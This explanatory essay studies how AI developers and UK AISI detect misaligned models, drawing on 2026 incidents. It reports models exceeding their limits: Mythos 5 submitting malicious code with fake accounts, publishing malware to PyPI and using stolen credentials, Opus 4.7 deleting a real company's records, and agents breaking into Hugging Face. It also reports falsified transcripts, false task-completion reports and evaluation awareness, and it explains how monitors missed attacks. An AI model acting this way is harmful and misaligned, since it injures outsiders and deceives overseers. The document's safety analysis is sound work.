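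A consistency check can also target a named motive. To test for favouritism, Anthropic checks whether a model rates a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, the difference was under 0.2 points out of 10, according to *Section 4b* of a summary of its system card.

Tests of ability support a safety argument that doesn't require guessing a model's motive. A model that can't keep a secret, or can't plan without writing the plan down, will struggle to carry out a hidden plot, whatever the plot is for. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar argument in 2025, when they tested models for stealth and for knowledge of their own circumstances. The argument gets weaker as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude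 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests models from several developers. In 2025, it looked for models that would sabotage safety research. UK AISI called the early evidence encouraging, but warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when confident of success.

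### A safety argument from absent goals

Developers also use these tests to argue that a model is safe to release. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview if the model were coherently misaligned, meaning roughly that it consistently pursued harmful goals of its own. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no "unknown propensities" that would make it riskier.

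The strength of this argument depends on the assessment's recall. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having gained a harmful hidden goal in training, and models without one always pass. Passing then lowers that chance to about 1% if the assessment's recall is 90%, but only to about 7% if its recall is 30%. Auditing games give some idea of recall on planted goals, but nobody has measured it on goals that arose by accident.

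Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that some of its statements applied only to failures similar to those it had already found in Mythos Preview, not to all future alignment risks. It also clarified that it had adversarially tested only one key component of a monitoring system.

Evaluation awareness may also reduce a detector's recall, because a model with a hidden goal would have the most reason to behave well when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

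Even an assessment that caught every coherent harmful goal wouldn't rule out serious harm, because a model can cause it while pursuing the task it was given, as Mythos 5 did a few months later.

### Malicious code in a stranger's project

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately turned on internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Cyber Daily reports that the exercise also had no apparent solution because of a mistake in its setup.

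Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

UK AISI's security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the team contained the incident within about an hour. It then found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those runs.

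At first, the investigators weren't sure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a longer study of this question, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In that study, the researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and let it continue in a simulation. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

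After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A consistency check that compares a model's answers with its actions exposed a problem without requiring researchers to assume a harmful goal. Five other models also often attacked after saying that an attack would harm real people. But the result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

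Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the behaviour to *motivated reasoning*, probably in favour of completing the task. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that would let the model continue, which random mistakes probably wouldn't do. The researchers acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence of how training caused this.

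They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Before release, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. The 8% may be too low, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in most runs, but the earlier tests still seem to have missed a large difference.

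The reasons models gave for stopping are a good argument for paying some attention to motive. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, so it would pass if scored on that act alone. But when it stopped, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Claude Opus 5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore be more likely to attack if attacking became easier.

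Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. The scenarios can't show whether better training explains the improvement or the models behave better when they suspect a test.

### Similar attacks for different reasons

Anthropic had already found four similar incidents in its own records. In each, the instructions for a hacking exercise said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

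In one case, Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or other credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records.

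The investigators explain the two models' attacks differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the attack was authorised as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had given permission. Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation, but evidence against this hardly changed its actions until it became unambiguous. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This resembles the engineer who copies files only from the server she thinks nobody is watching, except that the model changed its answers rather than its attacks.

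In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, it revised this explanation, saying it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned tasks. A rule against contacting unapproved systems would have flagged both attacks without anyone having to determine why Claude acted as it did.

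### Scores and secrets

Also in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Henry (2026) writes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and couldn't question the main model. The agents had believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

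This suggests an interest in scores, and an experiment by Anthropic offers some support. Anthropic tested eight production models in a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of them attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. An auditor who assumed that agents would seek reward might therefore have anticipated this kind of incident. But the experiment used a different model, so it can't establish why OpenAI's agents acted as they did.

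A much smaller incident fits the usual lists of motives less well. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in AI agents that had their own email accounts. One agent was supposed to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

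Shapira and colleagues treat this as a failure of proportion and judgement. The agent's action reduced its own abilities, which is nearly the opposite of what a power-seeking detector is designed to detect. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. Checking the reports against the state of the computer would catch such cases regardless of why the reports were wrong.

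### Which detectors would have fired?

Nobody ran all three of the following detectors on these incidents. The answers in the table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Incident | Check for power-seeking | Act-based rule | Anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the open-source project | Possibly | Yes, if it banned contact with outsiders | Yes |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Probably | Yes, if it banned publishing software | Probably |
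| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Probably not | Yes, if it listed the permitted targets | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Probably | Yes, if it banned access to outside systems | Probably |
| The disabled email program | No | Only if somebody had thought to protect the program | Probably |

The PyPI case partly supports the theory of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 was apparently trying only to finish its exercise, but it looked for money and used other people's credentials because these would help it finish. A detector for those actions could therefore have caught a model with no lasting goal of gaining power. A detector that searched the model's reasoning for such a goal would probably have found nothing. But gaining access is the assigned task in a hacking exercise, so a check for power-seeking behaviour would also flag many innocent runs.

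An anomaly check in effect exposed the UK AISI incident, since the security team noticed unusual data transfers. Whether the model's behaviour would also have looked unusual depends on the baseline. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), while the other models did so in 1 of 79. Its rate was about 16 times theirs, but only 2.6 times the average for all 122 runs. If UK AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the behaviour would have looked fairly normal. Opus 4.7's attack might also not have stood out, because the exercise seemed to require attacking a company's computers.

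Act-based rules do best in the table, but hindsight helps them a lot, since anyone who has read about these attacks can write a rule against them. UK AISI said that before the incident, it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid such behaviour. The email program is a better test of foresight, and few people would have thought of a rule to protect it.

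### Monitors in production

Anthropic has tested several of its own monitors on three of its incidents. Its *cyber classifiers* block hacking. *Auto mode*, a feature of its coding product, blocks dangerous actions the user probably doesn't want. Its *offline monitor* reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage, but also for unusual recklessness. The table shows the share of each attack they flagged, measured in turns for the classifiers and in actions for the other two.

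| Monitor | Mythos 5 and PyPI | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, no share given |

The classifiers flag hacking whatever the reason for it, which makes them look reliable. But they also flag legitimate hacking exercises, often from the instructions alone, so a flag in a cybersecurity evaluation is weak evidence that the model is misbehaving. Anthropic therefore doesn't use the classifiers in those evaluations.

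The offline monitor missed the attack on PyPI because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic showed it only the instructions, actions and results. But removing the reasoning isn't a complete solution, since the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model hadn't eventually written that it had harmed a real system.

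Anthropic has since introduced monitors that stop a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. They reliably catch the known incidents, but Anthropic built them after learning of at least some of those incidents, so this is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI now uses a monitor that reads models' reasoning. It wasn't running at the time of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI says it would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand.

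Monitors can also read a model's activations. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. His team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic wants them partly because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch with monitors that read only text.

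### How many incidents did the searches miss?

After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. UK AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

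The first scan was well suited to finding attacks over the internet, because a model has to use the internet whatever its reason for attacking. But it could easily have excluded a transcript in which a model quietly weakened a safety test on a company's own computer. Claude might also share some biases with the models it reviewed.

There is a standard way to estimate how many cases two searches missed. If the first finds $n_1$ cases, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both, the estimated total is

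$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and the later one found four, including the same three. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 3, or four incidents in total, which would mean that none are missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every incident is equally likely to be found. Both searches looked for internet access, so if there were also ten cases of quiet sabotage that neither could detect, the estimate would still be four.

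The incidents are valuable evidence that released models can attack real people without any apparent goal beyond their task. But there are only a few, most come from hacking exercises, and investigators had to infer the motives afterwards. They can't show how common each motive is among misaligned models, which a detector's designer would need to know to choose which motive to look for.
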